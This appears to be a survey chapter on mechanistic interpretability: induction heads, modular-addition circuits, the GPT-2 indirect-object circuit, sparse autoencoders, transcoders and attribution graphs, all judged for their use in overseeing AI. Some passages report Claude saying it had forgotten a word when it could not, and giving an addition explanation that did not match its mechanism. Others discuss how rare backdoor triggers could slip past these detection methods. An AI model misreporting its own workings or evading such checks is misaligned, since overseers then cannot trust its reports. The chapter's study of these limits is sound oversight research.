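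The account of small models has held up well. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduced a minimal model to 19 adjustable quantities and found that three of them, which together make up an induction head, drove the fall in loss. Training only those three gave very similar results. The claim about large models is more doubtful. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) ablated both induction heads and "function vector" heads, which carry a compact representation of the task illustrated by a prompt's examples, and concluded that the function vector heads drive in-context learning. Few heads belong to both groups, although heads in each score fairly high on the measure for the other. The disagreement may arise partly because falling loss over a long text isn't the same as doing a task correctly from examples. Either way, finding a familiar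 mechanism in a large model doesn't establish that it produces most of the behaviour it appears to explain.

### Adding by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues described the Fourier method for modular addition in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers from 0 to 112, starting again from 0 after 112. The method is easier to follow on a 12-hour clock, where 8 + 6 = 2.

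Each number is a point on a circle, 30 degrees further round than the last. The network stores the cosine and sine of the angle. For 8 the angle is 240 degrees, giving (−0.5, −0.87), and for 6 it is 180 degrees, giving (−1, 0). School trigonometry then gives the cosine and sine of the combined angle:

$$\cos(a+b) = \cos a\cos b - \sin a\sin b = 0.5$$

$$\sin(a+b) = \sin a\cos b + \cos a\sin b = 0.87$$

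These correspond to 60 degrees, the position of 2. To choose an answer, the network scores each candidate by the cosine of the angle between it and this point. The right answer scores 1, but its neighbours, 1 and 3, score nearly as high, at 0.87. A second circle, on which each number is 150 degrees further round than the last, widens the gap. The right answer scores 1 there too, for a total of 2, while its neighbours score −0.87, for a total of 0. No wrong answer totals more than 1. Nanda and colleagues' network used five circles. If all five count equally, the right answer totals 5 and its neighbours about −2.

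There is good evidence that the network works this way. Of its 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a formula built from waves of a single frequency, one frequency for each circle. When the researchers replaced those neurons' activations with the formula, the loss rose by only 3% and accuracy didn't change. This is a much stricter test than deleting the neurons, because it requires a correct description of what they compute, not just evidence that they matter. When the researchers removed the five key frequencies from the output, performance fell to chance. When they removed everything else, the loss fell by 70%, so by that measure the five frequencies alone did better than the full output.

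*Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) also reports waves at a few frequencies in a different architecture, recurrent networks. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) analyses mathematically how such waves form in two-layer networks.

Nanda and colleagues mainly wanted to explain "grokking", in which a network first memorises its training examples and much later, apparently suddenly, learns to handle new ones. They trained their network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right, but did badly on the other pairs until about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%.

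Because they knew the mechanism, the researchers could measure how it developed during training. "Restricted loss" is the network's loss when only the five key frequencies remain in its output, and it falls as the rotation method improves. "Excluded loss" is the loss on the training pairs with those frequencies removed, and it rises when the network stops relying on memorised answers. For the first 1,400 epochs, the network only memorised. From then until epoch 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while the ordinary losses on training and test pairs stayed flat. After that, the network lost its memorised answers and began to do well on new pairs. The researchers attributed the change to weight decay, a penalty on large weights, because the rotation method needs smaller weights than memorisation. Grokking didn't occur without this penalty or something like it.

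So a general method was forming inside the network for thousands of epochs while the network would still have failed any test of it. An overseer would want this kind of advance warning about dangerous capabilities. But Nanda and colleagues could define their measures only because they had already reverse-engineered the trained network and knew which five frequencies to look for. They also say they cannot predict when a jump will occur.

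### The clock and the pizza

Later the same year, *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed that the rotation method, which it calls the clock, is only one of the ways networks learn to add. The clock has to multiply cosines and sines, which attention makes possible. Zhong and colleagues trained networks to add modulo 59 with attention held constant, so that it couldn't help with the multiplication. These networks also learned to add perfectly, but with a different method, which the paper calls the pizza.

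It starts from the same circle but takes the midpoint between the two numbers. On the 12-number clock, the midpoint of 8 and 6 is (−0.75, −0.43). It lies on a line through the centre at 30 degrees to the horizontal, and so do the midpoints of 0 and 2, 3 and 11, and every other pair that adds up to 2 on the clock. The network gets the answer by identifying which line, or slice of the pizza, the midpoint is on. On this circle alone, the method fails for numbers directly opposite each other, because their midpoint is always the centre, where all the lines cross. The network can't distinguish 10 + 4 from 1 + 7, for example, although the answers are 2 and 8.

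The formulas for the score of a candidate answer $c$ differ in a single factor, where $w$ is the angle between neighbouring numbers:

$$\text{clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c)) \qquad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor is 1 when the two inputs are equal and 0 when they are opposite, so the pizza formula predicts that the score of the correct answer depends on the distance between the inputs. Zhong and colleagues found that it depended strongly on distance in the constant-attention network but mostly didn't in a standard transformer. When they isolated single circles in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its outputs and the clock formula 75%. One circle gave 33% accuracy, but three gave 91%, because each circle works well for some inputs that the others handle poorly.

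Gradually increasing attention made networks switch quite sharply from the pizza method to the clock method. Wider networks switched at higher levels of attention. Both methods can reach 100% accuracy, so, as with the copies of BERT, they could not be distinguished by test scores.

The clock and the pizza can be counted as one algorithm or two, depending on the level of detail. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) hypothesises that both carry out the same geometric operation by different intermediate steps, and *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also argues for a common algorithm at a more abstract level. That may well be right, but the steps still matter for predicting where a network is likely to fail, since the pizza, unlike the clock, has trouble with numbers opposite each other on the circle.

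A less noticed result is more worrying for oversight. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers in Zhong and colleagues' main experiments arranged the numbers in clean circles. For transformers with two to four layers, the figure was between 6% and 12%. The others had lines, three-dimensional curves or other patterns, which the researchers left for future work. Their cutoff for a circle was strict, so some of these networks may use messy versions of the known methods. Even so, nobody had yet explained how most of the networks did what was about the simplest task in the field.

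### Picking the right name

Both addition studies used networks trained for the purpose. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) instead reverse-engineered a behaviour of GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads that OpenAI released in 2019. The task, indirect object identification, is the one Sun and Toneva later used to compare models. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

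Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output using "path patching", which changes an attention head's effect along only one route. This separates the head's direct influence from its influence through other heads. They identified 26 heads in seven groups.

At the second "John", "duplicate token heads" attend to the first "John" and record that the name has occurred before, and where. "Previous token heads" and induction heads together produce the same signal by another route. Induction heads usually help predict the next word, but here their output points to a position, so knowing their usual function would not have revealed what they do in this task. At the end of the sentence, "S-inhibition heads" (S stands for subject) use the signal to steer the attention of the "name mover heads" away from "John". The name movers attend to "Mary" instead and copy it to the output. "Negative name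 mover heads" make "Mary" less likely, perhaps because this limits the loss when the model makes a confident mistake.

Wang and colleagues discovered the seventh group by accident when they removed all the known name movers at once to check for any they had missed. They measured the gap between the model's scores for the two names, which averaged 3.56 before the removal, making "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". They expected the gap to collapse, but it fell by only 5% because other heads, the "backup name mover heads", had started copying the name. Anyone who had ablated the name movers and looked only at the answer would have concluded that they barely mattered. The researchers selected the eight most influential backup heads. Four had closely resembled name movers before the removal, but the others had behaved differently. One of those seemed to track and copy the subject of the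 clause, which is the name the model should avoid here.

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. This now looks wrong, or at least incomplete, because *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found the same kind of compensation in models trained without dropout. The compensation also occurs on text other than sentences about Mary and John. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) tested a model with about a billion parameters on a million tokens of its training data and found self-repair for many heads in the later layers. The repair was usually imperfect, which helps an inspector. Heimersheim and Nanda cite compensation of about 70% and point out that the remaining 30% is normally large enough to notice.

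### Testing whether an account is complete

When Wang and colleagues replaced every head outside their circuit with its average output, the circuit kept 87% of the full model's score. This sounds impressive, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. If a model has two separate routes to the same answer, a circuit with only one of them could score 100%. They therefore also required the circuit and the model to stay similar under damage. With $F$ as the average score, $C$ the circuit, $M$ the whole model and $K$ any set of heads from the circuit, the difference

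$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small for every choice of $K$. It was small when they chose heads at random, and when they removed whole groups. But when they searched for the worst case, they found sets of heads for which the difference reached 3.09, or 87% of the original score. Something in the model's behaviour on this task was still missing from their account, and the sets mixed heads from several groups in ways that made little sense to them. They had also left the feed-forward blocks alone, and the model couldn't do the task without those after the first layer.

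The account did predict a failure, however. If the model finds the right name by ruling out the repeated one, repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues added a sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names occurred twice before the model predicted the next name. The model rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence mentioned John instead. The researchers acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

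Later researchers disagree even about how well GPT-2 small does the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) found that the model preferred the right name only 57% of the time, and says the model doesn't solve the task. Differences in prompts and scoring probably explain much of this disagreement. If so, the behaviour the circuit describes may depend quite heavily on how the sentences are written.

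Testing for completeness has become more systematic. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) combines patching in both directions to find parts that can substitute for each other. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for backup heads and checks its results against the eight that Wang and colleagues documented, but someone must first supply the main heads. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) tests all 16,384 combinations of the 14 most influential heads, rather than a sample, in GPT-2 small and in five models of the same design trained from different random seeds. Doing the same with all 144 heads would mean testing about $2 \times 10^{43}$ combinations.

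The scores may also be misleading. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) found that the standard test can give the worse of two equal-sized circuits a higher score, because the test overwrites everything outside a circuit, which changes the conditions in which the circuit operates. An 87% score therefore doesn't measure how much of the mechanism someone has understood.

### Starting from a chosen task

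These studies show that training can produce precise mechanisms that nobody planned, and that people can find these mechanisms and test them by intervention. But the networks were small, and the work took much skilled manual effort. Researchers have since tried circuit analysis on a 70-billion-parameter model and developed attribution graphs to trace a model's computation with less manual work.

These examples are now so famous that an AI agent could reproduce a circuit from memory, which wouldn't show that it could find an unknown one. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, describes indirect object identification as the most-replicated task in circuit discovery and uses the published heads to check six algorithms. That check is sensible for a fixed algorithm, but not for an agent that may have read the paper. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) shows GPT-5 reciting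 the main groups of heads when asked, though it credits the work to Anthropic when Wang and most of the team were at Redwood Research.

The more basic limitation is that the researchers chose the behaviour before they looked for the mechanism. This hardly mattered for the addition network, because adding was all it had to do, so explaining addition explained nearly the whole network. But GPT-2 small does many things, and the 26 heads partly explain how it completes one kind of sentence. Patching needs a pair of prompts on which the model behaves differently. Researchers won't write that pair for a behaviour they don't suspect, so the parts responsible for it can go unnoticed however well the method works.

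## Breaking large models into features and circuits

Since 2023, researchers have relied mainly on sparse autoencoders to look for structure that nobody suspects. Anthropic has used sparse autoencoders and a successor, the transcoder, on two of its commercial Claude models.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) began with roughly the simplest language model that nobody could explain, a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons. They had already tried to train networks without superposition, hoping that each neuron would then have one meaning. This failed because training can favour a neuron with two meanings even when there is no superposition. Suppose a single neuron can only be on or off, and the text always contains exactly one of four equally common features, each of which determines the next token. If the neuron fires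 for only one feature, the model has to split its prediction evenly among three tokens whenever the neuron is off, and its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two features, the model always splits its prediction between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69. The researchers therefore decided to decompose the activations after training instead.

A sparse autoencoder does this with an encoder and a decoder. For an activation vector $x$, they compute

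$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i\cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

The encoder's learned weights $e_i$ and $b_i$ determine how strongly dictionary entry $i$ is active. The decoder multiplies each entry's direction $d_i$ by that strength and adds the results to get $\hat{x}$, a reconstruction of the original vector. The dictionary usually has many more entries than the vector has numbers, because superposition would let a layer hold more features than neurons. Bricken and colleagues tried dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries and trained them on 8 billion activation vectors.

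With so many entries, there are countless ways to reconstruct a vector, most of them meaningless. Training therefore minimises

$$L = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert$$

averaged over the data. The left-hand term penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the other penalises the total amount of activity, which pushes the autoencoder to use few entries at a time. The number $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between them.

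This penalty makes the autoencoder understate strong signals and lose weak ones entirely. Suppose one entry of length one, perpendicular to all the others, matches the activation perfectly with strength $a$. The autoencoder does best by giving that entry the strength $f$ that minimises $(a-f)^2+\lambda f$, which is $f=a-\lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. If $\lambda$ is 1, a strength of 3 comes out as 2.5, and a strength of 0.4 comes out as zero. Many newer autoencoders avoid the problem by dropping the penalty and keeping only the $k$ most active entries, a design known as TopK.

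The preference for few entries can also select the wrong explanation. In the toy model's pentagon, two features that aren't neighbours, each at a strength of 1, add up to the same vector as the feature between them at a strength of 0.62. For an autoencoder with all five directions in its dictionary, the penalty would be $2\lambda$ for the true explanation and $0.62\lambda$ for the false one, so it would give the false one. Such collisions will be rare if features in large models are rare enough, which the method assumes but doesn't test.

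### Labelling an entry and testing the label

Training produces directions and numbers but doesn't label them. To label an entry, researchers run a large amount of text through the model, collect the passages where the entry is most active, and ask a person or another language model what those passages have in common. They can score the label by how well a language model, given only the label, predicts where the entry will be active in new text.

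In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. One entry was most active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. It also responded to mentions in other languages and to photographs of the bridge, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text. They had another Claude model rate how well roughly 1,000 of the entry's activations matched the label "Golden Gate Bridge". Strong activations nearly always matched, while weak ones also occurred on other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges.

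These ratings measure whether the concept is present when the entry is active. Someone who wants to use an entry as an alarm also needs to know whether the entry is active whenever the concept is present, because an alarm with no false positives could still miss most of what it is supposed to catch. Templeton and colleagues found this second property much harder to measure.

A label based on passages also doesn't show that the model uses the entry. To test this, the researchers "clamp" the entry. They split the activation into the reconstruction and the leftover error, change the entry's strength in the reconstruction, add the error back and run the later layers on the result. When they clamped the bridge entry to ten times its normal maximum, Claude described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Raising an entry for errors in code made the model invent an error message for code that worked.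 Setting the same entry below zero made it predict what faulty code would have printed without the fault.

This is good evidence for the labels, since the researchers had chosen them without looking at these effects. But interesting results usually required setting an entry to strengths outside the range it reaches on real text, and its effects at ordinary strengths may differ.

There were also entries for secrecy, manipulation, sycophancy and biological weapons. Clamping the secrecy entry to five times its maximum made Claude write in its reasoning that it planned to lie to the user. A model that has learned to predict novels and news reports has to represent treachery somehow, and Templeton and colleagues warn against inferring much from the existence of such entries. It would be more informative to know when they become active without clamping. In one example, the researchers asked the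 model to "forget" a word, and it said it had, although a transformer can't do this. An entry for internal conflict was active just before the reply. When they clamped this entry to twice its maximum, the model revealed the word and said it could not forget it.

### How much of Claude 3 Sonnet the dictionaries covered

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the residual stream halfway through the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active on a token. In a sample of 10 million tokens, about 2% of the entries in the smallest dictionary were never active, compared with 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. The largest dictionary therefore had about 12 million active entries, only about 11 times as many as the smallest, although it was 32 times bigger.

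Larger dictionaries split concepts more finely. The smallest had one entry for San Francisco, and the largest had eleven. The larger dictionaries also had entries with no counterpart in the smaller ones, such as a group about earthquakes. An inspector with only the smallest dictionary would have had no sign that the earthquake entries were missing.

To measure what the dictionaries were missing, the researchers tested concepts they knew the model had. For each concept, they gave the model a phrase naming it, took the five dictionary entries most active on the last token, had Claude label each entry, and asked a person whether any label specifically identified the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name streets in many of them, but even the largest dictionary had entries for only about 60% of the 32 boroughs.

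Concepts that appeared more often in text were much more likely to have an entry. Across chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, a concept had a 50% chance of having an entry when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live entries. For the largest dictionary, that frequency is roughly one mention per 12 million tokens. Templeton and colleagues estimate that a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live entries. The model may still represent such a concept by combining broader ones, as "large city that isn't a capital" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. But an inspector reading labels one at a time would have to think of the combination to find the concept.

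This is a serious problem for oversight, because the things an overseer most wants to find may be rare in ordinary text. Templeton and colleagues thought the full set of features was probably orders of magnitude larger than the set they had found, even in the one layer they studied. They expected that finding every feature in every layer with their method would take much more computing power than training the model had taken.

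### From features to a computation

An autoencoder describes what a model represents at one point in the network, but not how the model computes that representation or uses it afterward. A transcoder comes closer to describing the computation because it predicts a feed-forward block's output from the block's input. It also uses few entries at a time, and researchers can replace the block with it. In a cross-layer transcoder, an entry reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one.

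In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They used it to draw attribution graphs, which show how features influence one another and the model's answer on a single prompt.

The transcoder doesn't reproduce the model exactly, so the researchers add an "error node" wherever its output differs from the real one. They also copy the model's attention patterns for that prompt and hold them fixed. Influences then simply add up, and the input to entry $t$ is

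$$\text{input}_t = \sum_s a_s\,w_{s\to t} + \text{contributions from errors and constants}$$

where $a_s$ is the strength of an earlier entry and $w_{s\to t}$ is the weight of its connection to $t$. Each product $a_s w_{s\to t}$ becomes an arrow in the graph. The researchers delete the parts that contribute little, group entries with similar meanings by hand, and are left with a diagram small enough to read.

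For example, Claude correctly completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph has one path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and another directly from Dallas to Austin. Since the graph describes the replacement and not Claude itself, the researchers tested it on Claude. When they suppressed the Texas entries and activated California entries they had found with a prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento".

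A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can also differ from what its graph shows. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. The graph instead showed one path estimating the sum and another working out its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Claude had presumably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and learned to do addition separately.

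### Planning a rhyme

The best-known graph shows how Claude completed a rhyming couplet. The researchers gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Since a language model produces one token at a time, they expected it to write most of the line without planning for the rhyme and choose a rhyming word only at the end.

In the graph, entries for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. Entries for the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated them. The "rabbit" entries then contributed to the choice of the last word and of "like", which sets up a comparison that can end with "rabbit".

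Lindsey and colleagues tested this by suppressing the "rabbit" entries at the line break, and Claude wrote a different line that ended naturally in "habit". In one test they suppressed both candidate words and activated an entry for "green" at each token in turn. The last word changed only when they did this at the line break. They then activated the entry for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time, often changing the whole line to do so. One poem about moonlight, which had ended in a "peaceful night", now ended in a meadow's "verdant green".

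This is strong evidence that the model sometimes represents a word well before writing it and shapes the sentence to reach it. The planning covers only about eight words, and it doesn't show that the model has long-term goals. The finding matters for oversight because the plan appeared nowhere in the text, and the researchers found it while expecting something else.

The same study shows how hard it is to interpret a negative result. The researchers found entries for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Claude may not have planned words in the other poems, or it may have planned words for which the transcoder had no entries. The graphs alone couldn't distinguish between these possibilities.

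Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases come from that quarter, and they say that even there they captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. One reason is that the graphs hold attention patterns fixed and leave out how those patterns form. In GPT-2 small's circuit for choosing between "Mary" and "John", an attribution graph would leave out how the name movers' attention is steered. Lindsey and colleagues found a similar gap in their own work, when a key step in finding the opposite of "small" in French seemed to run through attention.

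They conclude that finding no problem in a model with their methods would be only a "very modest update" against the hypothesis that it is dangerous. As a rough example, suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model contains a dangerous mechanism, and that a search would find such a mechanism 25% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls only to 7.7%. A search that would find it 95% of the time would lower the chance to about 0.6%. The 25% figure is taken from the methods' success rate on prompts, and it may well be too high here, because a graph covers a single prompt and the overseer would also have to choose one that sets off the mechanism.

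### Decomposing the weights

Some researchers think we should decompose a network's weights rather than its activations, because a catalogue of what the network represents doesn't explain what its weights do. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues split the weights into components, trained so that they add up to the original weights, each is simple, and the network needs only a few of them on any given input. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey reduced the computation needed and made training more stable in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025). Their components are rank-one matrices, the simplest kind, and they test which ones matter by randomly switching off those that seem unnecessary for an input and checking that the output stays the same. An advantage over autoencoders is that the components have to account for the network's actual weights. But the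 2025 tests mostly used toy networks with known mechanisms. In May 2026 Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, extended the approach to language models in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. Even with a complete list of components, researchers would still have to work out what each one does and how they interact.

### Different seeds, different dictionaries

If autoencoders found a model's true features, training one twice on the same activations should give roughly the same dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the random seed that sets the autoencoder's starting weights. They paired the entries of the two dictionaries to maximize their overall similarity. They counted an entry as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both matched it to the same partner, with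 a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 on each.

Two dictionaries of about 32,000 entries for Pythia 160M, a small language model, shared 42% of their entries. Two dictionaries of about 131,000 entries for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Some entries found by only one dictionary were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well, but its closest match in the other dictionary responded to fragments of longer words. Across nine dictionaries for Pythia 160M, about 35% of the entries in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight.

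The amount of disagreement depends on the type of autoencoder. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to a change of seed. Paulo and Belrose note that this earlier work on GPT-2 used smaller dictionaries and the older activity penalty, and they also found more overlap with that penalty than with TopK. But overlap fell as dictionaries grew, which weakens the hope that a large enough dictionary will converge on the right features.

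Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer a more reassuring explanation in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 entries, and estimated how often each entry reappeared under a new seed. The average was about 75%, though they compared only decoder directions, a looser test than Paulo and Belrose's. Most entries reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none.

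Removing stable entries made the reconstruction and the model's predictions much worse, but removing four times as many unstable ones had little effect. The unstable entries also tended to lie in the same region of activation space from one run to the next, even though their individual directions differed. The researchers built a more stable dictionary by pooling entries from several runs, with almost no loss in reconstruction quality.

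This answers much of the objection if the aim is to describe what a model usually does, but it is less reassuring if the aim is to find a rare danger. Unstable entries were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and they mostly responded to superficial things such as word fragments, capital letters and punctuation. A secret trigger phrase trained into a model could be similarly rare and superficial. An overseer should at least search several independently trained dictionaries, since one may contain an entry that the others lack.

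### Readable features in random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the kind of control that the dead-salmon paper calls for. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with their weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters labelled 100 sampled entries from each autoencoder, then used the labels to judge which tokens were marked correctly.

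In the larger models, labels for the random networks scored about as well as labels for the trained ones, and several standard measures of reconstruction were also similar. Scores fell to about chance when the researchers gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, which shows that the scoring itself worked.

A probable explanation is that text is already full of sparse, readable structure. A random network scrambles its input but doesn't destroy it, so an autoencoder can still find a direction that responds to the word "bridge". The autoencoder may therefore be describing the random network correctly, as Heap and colleagues acknowledge, but a readable label isn't evidence that training put that structure there.

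They also found that entries in later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they stood for more abstract concepts, while entries in random networks responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth. The standard scores missed this difference. In the smaller models, though, those scores did separate trained from random networks, and earlier work on chess-playing transformers had found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. So autoencoders can find things that training produced, but a high average readability score doesn't establish that they have. Clamping is better evidence because it tests what an entry does in the model.

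### Comparisons with simpler methods

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether sparse autoencoders were useful for a practical safety task, and published the results as *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*. The task was to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request absent from the training examples. An ordinary linear probe on the activations was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar requests. A probe that could use only one entry from the autoencoder's dictionary failed even on its training data. With about 20 entries, it did well on familiar requests but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones.

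The team also trained a probe on the autoencoder's reconstructions instead of the original activations. This probe also did worse on unfamiliar requests, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost information that mattered for the task. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed about half the gap. The team gave this line of research a lower priority.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on a wider range of concepts, using Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. It took 500 concepts from the labels of existing autoencoder entries, which ought to have favoured autoencoders. It tested how well each method could detect a concept in text and steer the model towards it. On a detection score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, autoencoder entries averaged about 0.70. A direction calculated by subtracting the average activation on text without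 the concept from the average on text with it scored 0.94. For steering, a language model rated responses from 0 to 2 on whether they included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently, and a response had to do well on all three to get a high overall score. Autoencoders averaged 0.17, while asking for the concept in the prompt averaged 0.89.

The labels were part of the problem. When Wu and colleagues used examples to pick the entry that best detected each concept, instead of trusting its label, the detection score rose to about 0.92. This is close to the simple method's score, but this selection requires the same labelled examples as the simple method. On steering, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov replied in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (2025) that entries responding to a concept in the input often have little effect on the output. Choosing entries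 by their effect on the output improved steering by a factor of two to three and made autoencoders competitive with some methods that need labelled data.

Defenders can also reply, as Peng and colleagues do, that these tests measure how well a method detects known concepts, whereas autoencoders are better suited to discovering unknown ones. Templeton and colleagues offer some evidence of this advantage when examples are scarce. In a few case studies, they built directions by subtraction from the same handful of examples they had used to find an autoencoder entry. They couldn't interpret any of these directions, and most failed to steer the model. Developers' use of autoencoders to find "persona" features in misbehaving models also suggests that autoencoders are useful for discovery.

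The defence seems right but limited. One could reasonably use an autoencoder to find concepts to look for and then build probes to detect them. But this doesn't help with concepts the autoencoder misses, and in the London test about 40% of the concepts had no entry.

### Curves cut into pieces

An autoencoder treats a feature as a direction with a strength, but some concepts don't fit this description. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, for instance. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found curved arrangements ("manifolds" in mathematics) for ages, temperatures and colours in Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved an activation smoothly from the centre of the "Wednesday" cluster to the centre of "Thursday", the model's answers also changed smoothly, so the shape seems to affect what the model does.

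The days of the week also show why an autoencoder might split a curve into separate entries. If the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius one, a dictionary could cover the circle with four entries, pointing up, down, left and right. A day at angle $\theta$ then needs a total activity of $|\cos\theta|+|\sin\theta|$, which averages about 1.27 over the seven days. With seven entries, one for each day, the total is always exactly 1. Both dictionaries reconstruct every day perfectly, but the activity penalty favours the one with seven entries, in which an inspector would see a label for each day and no entry for the weekly cycle.

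Real dictionaries are messier than this. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes a curve that arranges words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", running from "door" through "car" to "wire". An autoencoder split it across 23 entries. Their automatic labels included words beginning with "Hor", the word "Corporate" in titles, human evolution, right-angled triangles and the boundaries between XML tags. A reader could not tell from these labels that the entries had to do with rhyme. Bhalla and colleagues found that autoencoders typically use an inefficient mixture of covering a curve with one small group of entries and dividing it up between entries.

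They don't conclude that autoencoders have failed, because if the reconstruction is accurate, the curve must still be present in the combined activity of the entries. The autoencoder doesn't show which entries belong together, so they looked for groups whose members tend to be active together or to exclude one another. On artificial data with known curves, this recovered the right groups without labels, and on real models it found both familiar structures and new ones. They call the approach unreliable because some entries respond to a mixture of things, but they think it is the best option until someone invents a better kind of dictionary.

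Their account would also explain some of the other negative results. A curve can be divided in many equally good ways, so different seeds would produce different dictionary entries. Steering would be unreliable because pushing an activation along a single entry would move it off the curve and into a region the model doesn't normally use. But it isn't known how many of a model's features are curved, and some of the disagreement between dictionaries may have other causes.

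### What the reconstruction error can hide

Templeton and colleagues' three dictionaries each explained at least 65% of the variance in Claude 3 Sonnet's activations, so the reconstruction error could contain up to 35%. Because variance is a squared quantity, the error vector would then be about 59% as long as the activation, measured from the average activation. Even a dictionary that explained 99% of the variance would leave an error a tenth as long as the activation.

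Variance is also a poor guide to importance. Whether a model refuses a request might depend on a small difference in one direction, while most of the variance comes from topic, language and grammar. An autoencoder reduces its loss more by reconstructing large, common signals than by preserving a small, rare one. Google DeepMind's probe on reconstructed activations suggests that this loss of information is a problem in practice.

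A better test is to replace the model's activations with the reconstructions and see how much worse its predictions become. Researchers usually compare the increase in loss with the increase from replacing the activations with zeros. This measures how the reconstruction error affects the model's behaviour, but only on average over ordinary text, so an error that mattered on only one token in a million would barely change the result.

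In normal use the error has no effect on the model, because the model runs on its original activations and the autoencoder only describes them. But an overseer may mistake that description for a complete one. If the overseer finds nothing worrying in a list of 300 active entries, that finding covers only the reconstruction. Anything in the error has no label and can't appear on the list.

Attribution graphs at least show part of this gap, because they include error nodes alongside the labelled entries. If much of the influence on an answer runs through error nodes, the graph hasn't explained that answer. Researchers can also calculate the error for each input, so an overseer could flag inputs with unusually large errors as unexplained. A small error would be weaker evidence that nothing was missed, since a small part of an activation can change what the model does.

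## The dispute over whether single neurons can be read

Researchers turned to learned dictionaries because a model's own neurons seemed unreadable. Nick Cammarata, a researcher now at Goodfire, helped establish that view, but in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* he argued that it was a mistake. He claims that most neurons in modern models have one main job that a person can recognise.

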